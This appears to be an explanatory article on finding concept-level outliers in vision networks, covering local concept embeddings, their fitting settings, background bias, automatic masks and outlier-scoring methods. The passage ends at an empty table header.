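# Concept-level outliers and hard cases in vision models

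## What it means for an image to be an outlier of a concept

A concept-level outlier is an instance of a category, such as "car" or "cat", that a neural network represents very differently from most other instances of that category. The term is used in the study of vision networks, which learn from large collections of photographs to name or locate objects in images. Such a network turns each photograph into a long series of numbers, and these numbers are similar for most photographs of cats. The few exceptions interest people who build or check vision systems, because an odd representation can point to a faulty label, a rare pose or an unusual background, and possibly to a photograph that the network will get wrong.

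"Concept" here means any category or attribute, such as "truck" or "striped", that a person can understand and apply to an image or a region of it. An instance is one occurrence of a concept in one image.

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) searched for such outliers in six networks from 2019 to 2021. One outlier for the concept "person" was a photograph that shows only a hand. The label is correct, since the hand belongs to a person, but the photograph lacks the face, torso and legs that most photographs of people have in common.

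### From a photograph to a vector

A vision network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the numbers that the layer before it put out and computes new ones from them. The first layer receives the colours of the pixels, and the last one puts out the answer, for instance a score for every category. In between, the output of a layer usually keeps the layout of the photograph: it is a coarse grid over the image, with the same number of values at every grid position. This grid is the activation map, and each of the values at a position belongs to one channel. DETR, an object detector from 2020 and one of the six networks, has 256 channels in its middle layers, so each patch of the hand photograph becomes 256 numbers. (Vision transformers, a newer family of designs, process the patches as a list, but one can put the list back into grid order.)

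Those 256 numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, the layer's latent space. Each layer has its own latent space, and two patches that lie close together in one layer may lie far apart in the next. Work on concepts assumes that, in a well-trained network, patches that show the same kind of thing activate similar channels and so lie close together.

A concept vector is a direction in this space, written as a list of weights, one for each channel. Applying a "person" vector to the hand photograph means multiplying each of the 256 values at a grid position by its weight and adding the products. A standard function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A value above one half marks the position as "person", and a lower value marks it as background. Repeating this at every position gives a rough silhouette of whatever the vector picks out. Finding good weights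 requires photographs in which someone has outlined the people by hand. A program adjusts the weights until the silhouettes match those outlines as closely as possible.

### Why one vector per concept hides the unusual instances

Net2Vec, a method from 2018 that Mikriukov and colleagues took as their starting point, fits a single vector to the whole collection. It looks for the weights v that make the total mismatch smallest:

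v = argmin Σₓ L(P(v; x), cₓ)

Here x runs over the photographs, P(v; x) is the silhouette that v produces for photograph x, cₓ is the manually drawn outline, and L measures how badly the two disagree. The photograph of the hand contributes one term to this sum. If the other photographs show people's heads and torsos, the best weights will suit those, and the hand will have almost no influence on them.

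Suppose a model has only two channels, one that responds to heads and torsos and one that responds to bare skin. Ninety-nine ordinary photographs of people have the values (0.9, 0.3), and the photograph of the hand has (0.1, 0.95). The average of all hundred is about (0.892, 0.307). The hand is about one unit away from this average but has shifted it by only about a hundredth, so someone who inspects only the average would not suspect that the hand is there. A fitted concept vector is not an average, but one image among many has a similarly small effect on it.

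Repeatedly fitting the single-vector method to random subsets of the images is unlikely to bring out the rare instances. Mikriukov and colleagues calculated the odds for a collection of 100 images in which ten form a distinct sub-concept. A random draw of ten images has about a 6 in 100 trillion chance of containing exactly those ten, and about an 8 in ten million chance of containing at least seven of them. They add that a linear model averages out small sub-concepts even when it trains on as few as 50 to 100 images.

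To fix this, they shrink each subset to a single image and fit one vector to it, which they call a local concept embedding. A concept then corresponds to a cloud of vectors. The cloud may have several dense regions, which suggest sub-concepts. It may also overlap with the cloud of another concept, which is called concept confusion. Vectors that lie far from the rest of the cloud are outliers.

A single global vector can catch some outliers without a cloud of local vectors. If the global "person" vector produces a poor silhouette for the hand photograph, the photograph can be flagged as an outlier. But a single vector does not record how the instances lie relative to one another, so it would not show what else the photograph resembles or whether it is alone or one of forty similar pictures. It would also miss a hand that it happened to outline well. These limitations do not mean that single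 vectors outline objects poorly. In tests by Mikriukov and colleagues, Net2Vec's single vector did better than the plain average of all local vectors and about as well as averages taken within clusters.

The best measurements of how complicated the clouds are concern their overlap. Mikriukov and colleagues took 19 categories from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with hand-drawn outlines, then pooled the local vectors and clustered them. They measured the share of vectors that belonged to the most common category in their cluster. This share would be near 1 if each category had its own region, but it ranged from 0.22 to 0.61, depending on the network and the layer. Some of this mixing may come from the method, because a vector fitted to a cat on a sofa captures what distinguishes the cat from that sofa, and the same cat on a lawn would get a different vector. Still, values this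 low are hard to reconcile with one well-separated region per concept.

The evidence for sub-concepts is mostly pictures. The "car" vectors of the two object detectors fell into groups that look like near, middle-distance and distant cars. The vectors of the four classifiers formed only the near and middle-distance groups, perhaps because the classifiers had trained on photographs in which a single object fills most of the frame. The researchers set the threshold for these groups by hand.

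### What the definition leaves open

An instance is a concept-level outlier when its representation lies far from those of most other instances of the same concept. This depends on the concept, the collection, the network and the layer, so calling an image an outlier means little without specifying them. For example, a picture of a hand can be an outlier among pictures labelled "person" but ordinary among pictures labelled "hand". It might stop being an outlier if several thousand more hands were added to the collection under the label "person". Another network, or another layer of the same network, may also place it differently.

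The phrase "far from most" is also ambiguous. Forty photographs of hands may lie close to each other and far from the concept's other images. They could count as forty outliers or as one small sub-concept, depending on how one measures distance, and reasonable measures give different results.

### Unfamiliar sources and wrong answers

Concept-level outliers differ from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source unlike the training data. The hand photograph comes from MS COCO, and DETR was trained on other photographs from that collection, so the photograph is in-distribution for DETR. EfficientNet, another of the six networks, was trained on ImageNet, so strictly speaking every MS COCO picture is OOD for it, whether or not it shows a hand.

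Mikriukov and colleagues point out that out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors may miss an image in which the object and background are each familiar but their combination is new. When a detector does flag an image, it is hard to tell which concept in it triggered the alarm.

Conversely, an image can be OOD without being an outlier of its concept. The same researchers also ran their method on 165 photographs from a public collection of capybara pictures, which they describe as unseen by all six networks. The capybara vectors gathered near those of other animals and sometimes got mixed up with those of bears. In DETR, the silhouettes fitted the outlines better than they did on MS COCO. The overlap, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.83 to 0.91 across layers, against 0.64 to 0.75 on MS COCO, presumably because the scenes are simple and the animals close to the camera. A clear close-up of one capybara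 is therefore an OOD input, but people would call it a fine example of the animal. If the network's possible answers don't include "capybara", none of them is correct for this image.

An image is misclassified when the network's output differs from the label. (The wider term "hard case" also includes images that the network barely classifies correctly.) For example, a classifier could plausibly classify a photograph of a pickup as a car, because the MS COCO label "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and the vectors for cars extend well into the truck region. But the pickup would lie in a crowded part of the latent space, near many other pickups also labelled "truck". It also comes from a familiar source, and nobody would find the picture strange.

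Mikriukov and colleagues do not report whether any network failed on the hand. They assume that networks are prone to fail on concept-level outliers, and they leave testing that assumption to future work. Treating "outlier" as a synonym for "error" would take for granted a link that has to be measured.

### Typicality, or what people find odd

People have their own sense of which members of a category are good examples of it. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked students to rate the members of ten categories, including fruit, birds, vehicles and furniture. Each category had 50 to 60 members, and the scale ran from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one or a non-member. She explained to the students that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which they would rather own.

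The 209 students whose forms Rosch analysed agreed closely. When she split them randomly in half, the two halves' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher. For nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the top-rated member a score of 1. However, they were rating words rather than photographs, and a particular photograph of a robin can be a poor example even though a robin is an excellent example of a bird.

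Psychologists use the term typicality for this graded quality, meaning how good an example of its category people judge something to be. *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) adds that people agree about good and poor examples even where they dispute the category's boundary. People also confirm category membership faster for typical members than for atypical ones, and children learn the typical members earlier. English speakers can mark the difference with words like "technically": a penguin is "technically" a bird, but it would be odd to say so of a robin.

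Rosch warned against assuming that each category has a single stored prototype. For natural categories, she wrote, "prototype" is only a convenient way to talk about many judgements of degree. Her warning also applies fairly well to concept vectors, because a single fitted direction can be mistaken for the concept itself.

A footnote in the same chapter discusses a measure of typicality that is closely related to outlier scores. The psychologist Amos Tversky had proposed that the most typical member of a category is the one with the highest summed similarity to all the others. Summing distances instead, and looking for the highest total, gives essentially the score that Mikriukov and colleagues use to find outliers. Rosch objected that Tversky's measure leaves out half of what makes a member typical, because typical members also have little in common with neighbouring categories. The same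 objection applies to outlier scores of this kind. People may consider a pickup a poor example of a truck because it looks a good deal like a car, but a sum of its distances to other trucks doesn't reflect that resemblance.

So human judgement and network distance can differ. Suppose half of the bird photographs in a collection show penguins. People will still rate the penguin a poor example of a bird. But a penguin from this collection has many close neighbours in the latent space, so it need not be an outlier there, and a network trained on these photographs is likely to classify it correctly.

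*Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images* (Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues, 2015) presents 1,001 photographs that people find abnormal. Viewers' reasons fell into three groups: the object itself (a missing part, an unusual material), its context (an odd place or size) and the whole scene. Five networks from 2012 to 2015 gave a wrong first answer on 75 to 78 per cent of these images, compared with 31 to 39 per cent on a standard test set. Abnormal images were not always the ones the networks got wrong, since they classified about a quarter of the abnormal images correctly and about a third of the standard ones incorrectly. These networks are long out of date, so their error rates can't be applied to current ones.

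Human judgments of typicality also vary with the point of view the rater adopts. Medin and Shoben (1988) describe a study in which American undergraduates rated the same categories from several points of view, such as that of a French person or a business person. The raters agreed with each other when they took the same point of view, but hardly at all when they took different ones.

An image can also be an outlier of a concept only because of an annotation mistake. Mikriukov and colleagues found a capybara picture in which the annotator had marked only the animal's outline. If the same mistake were made on an ordinary full-length portrait from the training source, the vector fitted to that outline would separate a thin line from everything else, including the rest of the person, so it might land far from the other "person" vectors. Viewers would notice nothing odd about the photograph, and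 the mistake can't affect the network's output because the network never receives the outline as input. The hand photograph is a less clear example, because most people would probably also call it a poor picture of a person.

The order of the work largely follows from these distinctions. An analyst first represents each instance as a vector, then scores and ranks the vectors by their distance from the rest. The analyst next compares the ranking with what people find atypical, then diagnoses the top-ranked images, since a bad outline and a rare pose call for different treatment. The analyst can then test whether the outliers coincide with the network's errors. The last step is to repair the labels, the data or the model.

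## How to turn each labelled instance of a concept into a vector

Fitting a local concept embedding (LoCE) requires a trained network, a photograph and a mask. The mask is a hand-drawn outline stored as a grid, with a 1 wherever the photograph shows the concept and a 0 everywhere else. The fitting produces a list of weights, which is the point in latent space that later steps compare with other points.

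A LoCE describes one concept in one photograph, even if the photograph contains several instances of that concept. If a street scene shows one near car and three distant ones, the "car" mask covers all four and the scene gets a single "car" vector. Mikriukov and colleagues considered fitting a vector to each object instead, which would require a separate mask for every car and some way to stop the other three cars from counting as background.

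### Fitting the weights

The analyst runs the photograph through the network, which does not change, and saves the activation map of one layer. As with any concept vector, the weighted sum of the channels gives a raw silhouette:

P(v; x) = p(Σₖ vₖ fₖ(x))

Here fₖ(x) is the grid of values in channel k for photograph x, and vₖ is that channel's weight. The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so a function p enlarges it to the size used for comparison with the mask. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns the weighted sum at each position into a value between 0 and 1. It maps zero to one half, so a position counts as part of the concept when its weighted sum is positive.

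Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for skin-like colours and one for fine lines, and the photograph shows a hand on a wooden table. The hand's positions have the values (0.9, 0.3), because skin has some creases, and the table's positions have (0.3, 0.9). With the weights (4, −3), the weighted sum is 2.7 for the hand and −1.5 for the table. The sigmoid turns these into 0.94 and 0.18, so the silhouette covers the hand but not the table.

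An optimisation program finds the weights by making this loss as small as it can:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [α σ(Pᵢ) cᵢ + (1 − α)(1 − σ(Pᵢ))(1 − cᵢ)]

N is the number of positions in the grid, and cᵢ is the mask's value at position i. The α term rewards high values inside the mask, and the 1 − α term rewards low values outside it. The foreground weight α is one minus the share of the image that the mask covers. If a car fills 5 per cent of a grid of 10,000 positions, α is 0.95. The 500 car positions then have a total weight of 475, as do the 9,500 background positions. Without this balancing, an empty silhouette would be right at 95 per cent of the positions.

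Mikriukov and colleagues leave the minus sign out of their formula. As printed, the expression grows as the silhouette comes to match the mask, so minimising it would produce a silhouette of the background. They took the loss from *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which correctly puts a minus sign in front of the same expression.

This loss lacks the logarithm found in binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, although both papers relate the two. With the logarithm, a position where the silhouette is badly wrong has a large effect on the weights during fitting. Without it, that effect is small, because the sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, and the fit can get stuck. Mikriukov and colleagues kept the formula to compare their results with Net2Vec, but they suggest replacing it. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe,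 Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted binary cross-entropy instead. A new project has little reason to keep the older loss.

### How Net2Vec and TCAV differ

Net2Vec's single vector for "cat" has to separate cats from every background in the collection, not just the background in one photograph. Net2Vec also sets each channel's strongest 0.5 per cent of values to on and the rest to off before weighting the channel, whereas LoCE uses the raw values. Net2Vec sets α from the average size of the concept, while LoCE sets it for each photograph.

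Fong and Vedaldi's results are the basis for weighting all the channels rather than looking for one "cat" channel. They fitted vectors for 682 concepts in AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Depending on the layer, the weighted combination outlined 76 to 92 per cent of the concepts at least as well as the best single channel. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few example images and objects that filled less than 1 per cent of the picture. Small objects are also a problem for LoCE.

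*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which needs no outlines. The user collects example images of a concept and trains a linear classifier to distinguish their activations from those of other images. Each photograph has a single label, so one photograph gives the classifier nothing to separate. A mask labels many positions within the photograph, so LoCE, unlike TCAV, can produce a vector for each image.

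*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that TCAV estimates whether a concept such as "woman" mattered to a prediction such as "doctor". LoCE does not estimate this. A good LoCE silhouette shows only that a layer contains enough information to find the person, and the network may not use that information in its prediction.

Stretching a 16 × 16 activation map to 100 × 100 gives 10,000 labelled positions but only 256 independent measurements. Schwalbe and colleagues say a fit typically has up to 500 weights. A fit to one photograph can therefore have more weights than measurements, and many different vectors may then outline the object equally well. Outlier detection depends on the distances between vectors, and two equally good vectors for the same photograph could lie far apart. This could happen even if the silhouettes are not overfitted, as Mikriukov and colleagues' argument that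 a linear model is too simple to overfit would imply. Starting every fit from the same point therefore helps.

### The study's networks, data and settings

Mikriukov and colleagues used 3,212 masks from 2,382 MS COCO images: 500 of people, 1,622 of vehicles and 1,090 of animals. They added 2,147 masks from 1,449 images in PASCAL VOC, an older public collection with simpler scenes, and the 165 capybara photographs. They chose the settings using 950 MS COCO samples, 50 for each category.

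The table lists the six networks. Its last two columns give ranges across the tested layers. The first of these columns shows the share of fits that failed with the recommended settings, and the second shows the similarity between the vectors of a clean photograph and its noisy copy, where 1 means no change.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Failed fits (%) | Similarity under 10% Gaussian noise |
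|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | convolutional classifier | 5.5 | 0.1–1.2 | 0.59–0.67 |
| EfficientNet | convolutional classifier | 5.3 | 0.7–4.5 | 0.62–0.69 |
| ViT | transformer classifier | 86.6 | 1.2–10.2 | 0.79–0.85 |
| SWIN | transformer classifier | 28.3 | 6.7–96.7 | 0.47–0.66 |
| YOLOv5 | convolutional detector | 7.2 | 0.4–22.2 | 0.58–0.71 |
| DETR | transformer detector | 41.0 | 0.2–1.2 | 0.62–0.79 |

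The recommended starting value for every weight is zero. The sigmoid output at every position then starts at one half, where the sigmoid is steepest and the weights respond most readily. In one DETR layer, 96.6 per cent of the fits failed when all weights started at one, compared with 1.2 per cent when they started at zero. In SWIN's first layer, however, zero had the highest failure rate of the four options tested.

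The failure rate alone can also be misleading. In one YOLOv5 layer, no fits failed when they started at one, and 4.5 per cent failed when they started at zero. But the average overlap between silhouette and mask (the area they share divided by the area that either covers) was only 0.16 for fits that started at one, compared with 0.62 for those that started at zero. The silhouettes that started at one presumably spread over much of the picture, so they always touched the object but didn't outline it.

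**Optimiser.** AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight, runs for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. An epoch is one pass through the training data, here a single photograph, so each fit takes only 50 steps. Mikriukov and colleagues compared starting points and resolutions but report no comparison of learning rates. A quick check is to run some fits for 200 steps and see whether the vectors are still changing.

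They compare silhouette and mask at a resolution of 100 × 100 positions, which takes four times as much computation as 50 × 50. In the YOLOv5 layer with the most failures, the share of failed fits fell from 51.8 per cent at 50 × 50 to 22.2 per cent at 100 × 100 and 6.5 per cent at 200 × 200. The average overlap changed much less in most layers. They chose 100 × 100 as a compromise, but someone with a few hundred photographs and many small objects can probably use 200 × 200.

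### Choosing the layer

Early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and later ones to whole objects, so an early layer may be enough for "striped", while "truck" needs a deeper one. With a transformer, the analyst drops any entries in the layer's output that don't belong to an image patch, then arranges the rest back into a grid. This doesn't work for DETR's decoder, whose outputs correspond to possible objects rather than places in the image.

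Mikriukov and colleagues measured both the quality of the silhouettes and how often a vector's nearest neighbours belong to the same category. The layer that is best on one measure is often not the best on the other. The table gives the average overlap on MS COCO and a retrieval score for the five nearest neighbours, which would be 1 if all of them shared the category. The three values in each cell are for a middle layer, a deep layer and the last layer tested.

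| Network | Overlap with the mask | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.40 |
| EfficientNet | 0.65 / 0.61 / 0.54 | 0.34 / 0.48 / 0.61 |
| ViT | 0.66 / 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.28 / 0.41 / 0.56 |
| SWIN | – / 0.61 / 0.55 | – / 0.58 / 0.70 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.69 / 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.65 / 0.53 |
| DETR | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.73 / 0.39 |

In EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, vectors from the last layer produce the worst object outlines but retrieve the best neighbours. This is probably because a vector fitted to one photograph can rely on any feature that happens to separate the object from its surroundings. For example, an orange cat on a green lawn is easy to outline by colour alone, but the resulting vector contains little information about cats. The retrieval score is the better guide for finding outliers because outlier scores depend on the same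 distances.

An earlier layer sometimes works better than the last one. In DETR, the second encoder layer scores 0.73 and the sixth only 0.39. Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that connections from earlier layers let later layers specialise in particular detections. Detectors have many such connections, so it makes sense to test several layers before choosing one.

### Failed fits and noisy images

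They count a fit as failed when the silhouette and the mask do not overlap at all. One cause is a mask so small that it vanishes when the program shrinks it to the comparison grid, but this can't explain most of the failures. An empty mask would cause a failure in every layer of every network, yet in one MobileNetV3 layer the fit failed for only 0.1 per cent of the samples. If all six networks received the same 950 samples, at most about one sample can have had an empty mask.

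Most of the 22.2 per cent in the YOLOv5 layer must therefore have come from the layer or the optimiser. That layer works at the network's lowest resolution, other connections bypass it, and it mainly helps detect very large objects. SWIN's early layers did worse, with 96.7 per cent failures in the first. SWIN divides the image into windows and at first processes each one separately, so the parts of a single object may end up in different windows. Mikriukov and colleagues used only SWIN's later layers for their main analyses.

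Some fits that do not fail outright probably still miss the best vector. In EfficientNet's last layer, the LoCEs for animals reached an average overlap of 0.58 with their own masks, while Net2Vec's general vectors reached 0.64. The general vector was a possible solution for every photograph, so the best vector for each one would have scored at least as well. Part of the gap may exist because the loss does not measure exactly the same thing as overlap.

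A vector from a failed fit can lie far from the others and look like an outlier even when the photograph is ordinary. But deleting all such vectors risks discarding labelling errors and unusual representations, which Mikriukov and colleagues name among the causes of failure. It is better to keep the failed images in a separate list, refit them at a higher resolution and look at the ones that still fail.

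Adding noise to the photograph while keeping the mask the same also changes the vector. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the pixel range had little effect in most layers. The similarity between the original and noisy vectors was at least 0.91 in every layer except SWIN's last, where it was 0.79. At 10 per cent, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Replacing 1 per cent of the pixels with black or white ones lowered the similarity to 0.40 in DETR's second encoder layer, which had the best retrieval score.

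Mikriukov and colleagues call this robust, which seems too strong. After subtracting each vector's mean, as the measure does, two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.62 are about 0.87 of that length apart. The noise test doesn't compare this distance with the distance between the vectors of two ordinary cars, so we can't tell whether it is large. Without that comparison, a grainy photograph may rank near the top of an outlier list because of its grain.

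### The background is part of the vector

The hand on the table got the weights (4, −3), with which fine lines are evidence against a hand. Suppose the same hand appears in front of a smooth pink wall with the values (0.8, 0). Colour now hardly distinguishes the two, but the creases do. The weights (−1, 5) give 0.6 for the hand and −0.8 for the wall, so fine lines are now evidence for a hand. Changing only the background has made the hand's vector point in a very different direction.

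Vectors that capture an object's surroundings are useful when those surroundings are part of the question. A search that started from a cat next to a monitor mostly returned other cats near monitors or laptops, and a person with a surfboard led to other surfing scenes. These are hand-inspected examples, but they suggest that the vectors could also pick out familiar objects in unfamiliar places. The vectors are a problem when the question is about the object alone, because an ordinary cat may look like an outlier due to its surroundings.

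Schwalbe and colleagues measured how much the background matters. They cut out objects from 20 PASCAL VOC and 50 ImageNet categories and pasted them onto other scenes, such as fields, roads and engine rooms. They tested the vectors in the same six networks and in VGG16, an older classifier. A LoCE is not meant to work on other photographs, so they averaged the LoCEs of each category and compared the average with a Net2Vec vector.

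Changing the background had a large effect in some cases. The averaged "boat" vector's overlap was 20 per cent higher on fields than on a mixture of backgrounds, and 43 per cent lower among machinery. For 16 of the 20 PASCAL VOC categories, the original photographs had a larger advantage over pasted ones with averaged LoCEs than with Net2Vec. For sheep, the advantage was 39 per cent with averaged LoCEs and 18 per cent with Net2Vec. This is consistent with LoCEs taking in more of the usual surroundings, although averaged LoCEs often start from a lower overlap, which inflates the percentages.

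The measured changes for animals on roads are small, although the paper calls its results for road scenes alarming and expresses particular concern about animals. On roads, the Net2Vec vector lost 0.9 per cent for the red fox and 0.1 per cent for the horse, and gained 1.2 per cent for sheep. Boats and street signs lost about 10 per cent. All of these figures are averages over seven networks, none designed after 2021, so a single network could behave quite differently.

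To reduce the influence of the background, an analyst can paste the same cut-out onto several random scenes and fit one vector to all of them. Schwalbe and colleagues found that training on such images changed the vectors considerably, and that even one replacement per photograph gave useful results. If the vector still does badly on some backgrounds, the problem is probably in the network rather than the example photographs. However, a cow on a beach would no longer stand out because of the beach. If unusual objects and unusual backgrounds both matter, it is worth also fitting a vector to the original photographs.

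### Producing the masks automatically

Drawing thousands of masks by hand is the main practical obstacle to the method. Older segmentation tools such as SAM 2 speed this up, but someone still has to click on each object or draw a box around it. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example image, or both, and returns a separate mask for every matching object. Its weights are public, so researchers can now get masks for a nameable concept without marking any objects by hand.

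Meta reports that the model doubles the accuracy of existing systems on this task. We cannot tell from this relative figure how many masks will be wrong in a particular collection, or how far a slightly wrong mask moves a LoCE. Mikriukov and colleagues mention that automatic labelling could save work and warn that it may lower the quality of the explanations, but they did not test it.

Such masks are a particular problem for outlier detection because the instances they miss may well be the unusual ones that the analyst hoped to find. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) points out that results with phrases depend on how well the model connects the words with the image, and no longer just on well-placed clicks. The model has to recognise a lone hand as a "person" before it can outline it. If it doesn't, the photograph gets no mask and no vector, and drops out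 of the analysis.

Where image-level labels exist, they can help catch some of the model's misses. If the label is "person" and the model finds no person, someone should look at the photograph and outline the object with a few clicks. It also makes sense to draw perhaps a hundred masks by hand and fit a vector for each of those photographs twice, once with the hand-drawn mask and once with the automatic one. If the two vectors for the same photograph are about as far apart as the vectors of different photographs, the automatic masks are too rough for finding outliers.

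## How to score and rank the outliers

With one vector per image, the analyst can rank a concept's images by how far each vector lies from the rest. Mikriukov and colleagues used about the simplest score there is. For each vector v, they added up the Euclidean (straight-line) distances to all the other vectors of the same concept:

ΣL₂(v) = Σ ‖v − v′‖

The sum runs over every other vector v′, and the images with the highest totals are the outliers. The score has no settings to tune and takes little compute, since even 500 "person" vectors form only 124,750 pairs. The totals grow with the number of images, so an analyst comparing people with bears should first divide each total by the number of other vectors.

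A large total means that an image lies far from the middle of the cloud. That is a sensible definition of an outlier if the concept forms a single cluster, but if it forms two or three, the score can rank good images highest.

### Two distant cars and a broken mask

Suppose each vector has only one weight, so every car is a point on a line. Eight near cars lie at 0 and two distant cars lie at 10. Another car lies at 4, but only because its mask is broken.

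A near car's total is 24, made up of 10 for each of the two distant cars and 4 for the broken mask. A distant car's total is 86, and the broken mask's is 44. The analyst would therefore look at both distant cars before the broken mask, although nothing is wrong with the cars.

The order changes if the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour. Each near car has another near car at the same point, and the two distant cars also share a point, so all ten cars score 0. The broken mask scores 4 and ranks first.

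When a concept has one large sub-concept and one small one, cumulative distance mostly finds the small one. This is useful for learning which kinds of car are rare in a collection. A score based only on nearby vectors is usually better for finding annotation mistakes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses such a local score to recognise images from unfamiliar sources. It scales all vectors to length one and measures the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) instead averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours, at every grid position in networks that label each part of a scene. Both methods compare new images with a reference collection. An analyst who ranks a collection against itself has to exclude each vector from its own neighbours, or its nearest neighbour will always be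 itself.

The choice of k can reverse the ranking. With k = 2, the distance to the second-nearest neighbour is 6 for a distant car and 4 for the broken mask, so the distant cars rank first again. Averaging the two nearest distances instead gives 3 for the car and 4 for the mask, which puts the mask first, but averaging the three nearest gives 5.3 and 4, which puts the cars first. With k = 10, the average covers all the other points and equals the cumulative distance divided by ten, so ranking by cumulative distance is the same as ranking by average nearest-neighbour distance with the largest possible k.

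The choice of k determines how large a group must be to count as normal. Forty similar photographs of hands look ordinary when scored by distance to the fifth nearest neighbour, but all forty are outliers when scored by distance to the fiftieth. It helps to compute the ranking for several values of k, perhaps 1, 5 and 20, and look at the images whose rank changes most. An image that ranks high only for large k probably belongs to a small group.

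No value of k helps if there is a second broken mask at 4. With k = 1, every point then scores 0, and with k = 2, the distant cars come first again. Two similar mistakes form a small clump, just as two distant cars do, so someone has to look at the pictures to tell the mistakes from the cars. Duplicate photographs cause the same problem, because each copy gives the other a close neighbour.

### Scores that assume a shape

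Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. But if cars vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, the same distance is more surprising in the second. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

M(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. With a single weight, M is the number of standard deviations from the average. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this score to the activations of deep classifiers. It fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster to each class, uses the same Σ for all classes, and reports much better detection than with Euclidean distance.

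The method does badly on the eleven cars. Their average is 2.18 and their standard deviation is 3.86, so M is 0.57 for a near car, 2.03 for a distant car and 0.47 for the broken mask. The broken mask scores as the most typical car because it lies closest to the average, which matches none of the properly outlined cars.

The Mahalanobis distance also needs a lot of images. For a layer with 256 channels, Σ has 32,896 distinct entries, while the ten animal categories that Mikriukov and colleagues took from MS COCO had an average of 109 masks each. Σ has no inverse when there are fewer vectors than channels. Some programs then use a pseudo-inverse without warning, which normally gives every vector exactly the same score. Sharing Σ between concepts, as the 2018 method does between classes, avoids this because the vectors of all 19 categories contribute to it. Another remedy is to shrink Σ towards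 a simpler matrix.

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) allows for several clumps. It describes the cloud as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre μⱼ, a covariance matrix Σⱼ and a weight πⱼ, which is the cluster's share of the whole:

p(v) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(v; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

N is the height of the bell curve at v, the first Σ is a sum over clusters, and the outliers are the vectors with the lowest p(v). For example, with two clusters at 0 and 10, weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and a standard deviation of 1 for each, p is about 0.32 for a near car, 0.08 for a distant one and 0.0001 for the broken mask. Ranking from lowest to highest p puts the broken mask first and the near car last, which is the order someone looking for mistakes would want.

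The result depends on the number of clusters, though. If a third cluster settles on the broken mask, its p rises to 0.036, half that of a distant car. Mikriukov and colleagues propose two rules, one that flags vectors with a low likelihood and another that flags members of clusters with a low weight. The second rule would still catch the broken mask here, followed by the distant cars. They leave both for future work. A mixture also needs a Σⱼ for each cluster, which makes the shortage of images worse, so analysts often allow only simple shapes or reduce the number of dimensions first. (Dreyer (2024), in *Understanding the Extra Ordinary*, models relevance scores, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to a prediction, and so needs no concept labels.)

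Published work mostly shows nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores succeeding on images from unfamiliar sources, not which score best ranks the instances of one concept. A nearest-neighbour score with a small k and the cumulative distance are a reasonable pair for a first pass, because an image that ranks high on one and low on the other is informative.

### How common are concepts with several groups?

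The groups of near, middle-distance and distant cars in DETR and YOLOv5 are the clearest real case like the example. Mikriukov and colleagues found them with hierarchical clustering, which starts from single vectors and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They also found smaller groups among the "person" vectors, of people playing tennis or baseball, skiing and surfing. These groups reflect the surroundings at least as much as the people.

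They also fitted Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) to each concept's vectors and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. Many concepts got more than one, but this is weaker evidence of distinct groups than it seems, because a GMM also needs several Gaussians to fit a single curved or lopsided cloud.

Indirect evidence also suggests that not every concept forms one tight clump. In DETR's second encoder layer, the average of all of a concept's vectors reached an overlap of 0.45 with the masks, while averages within clusters reached 0.61. In ViT's last layer, the figures were 0.26 and 0.43. If every concept formed one tight clump, the two kinds of average would do about equally well. However, the comparison used the best-matching cluster average, which favors the clusters.

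Paulke, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, found no distinct sub-concepts with any of the three training methods they compared. They fitted LoCEs for roads, buildings, vegetation, cars and people in networks trained without labels on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. They had shrunk the images to 128 × 256 pixels and used each network's deepest layer, where a distant car may cover less than one grid position, so the result doesn't rule out sub-concepts in higher-resolution activation maps. Still, it means that an analyst has to check for sub-concepts in each new network.

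Overlap between different concepts is better documented. Mikriukov and colleagues define purity as the share of pooled vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Their program started with the largest cluster and kept splitting until more than 80 per cent of a cluster belonged to one category or the cluster held fewer than 5 per cent of the vectors. The table gives the average purity over 50 random samples for a middle layer, a deep layer and the last layer tested.

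| Network | Purity on MS COCO | Purity on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
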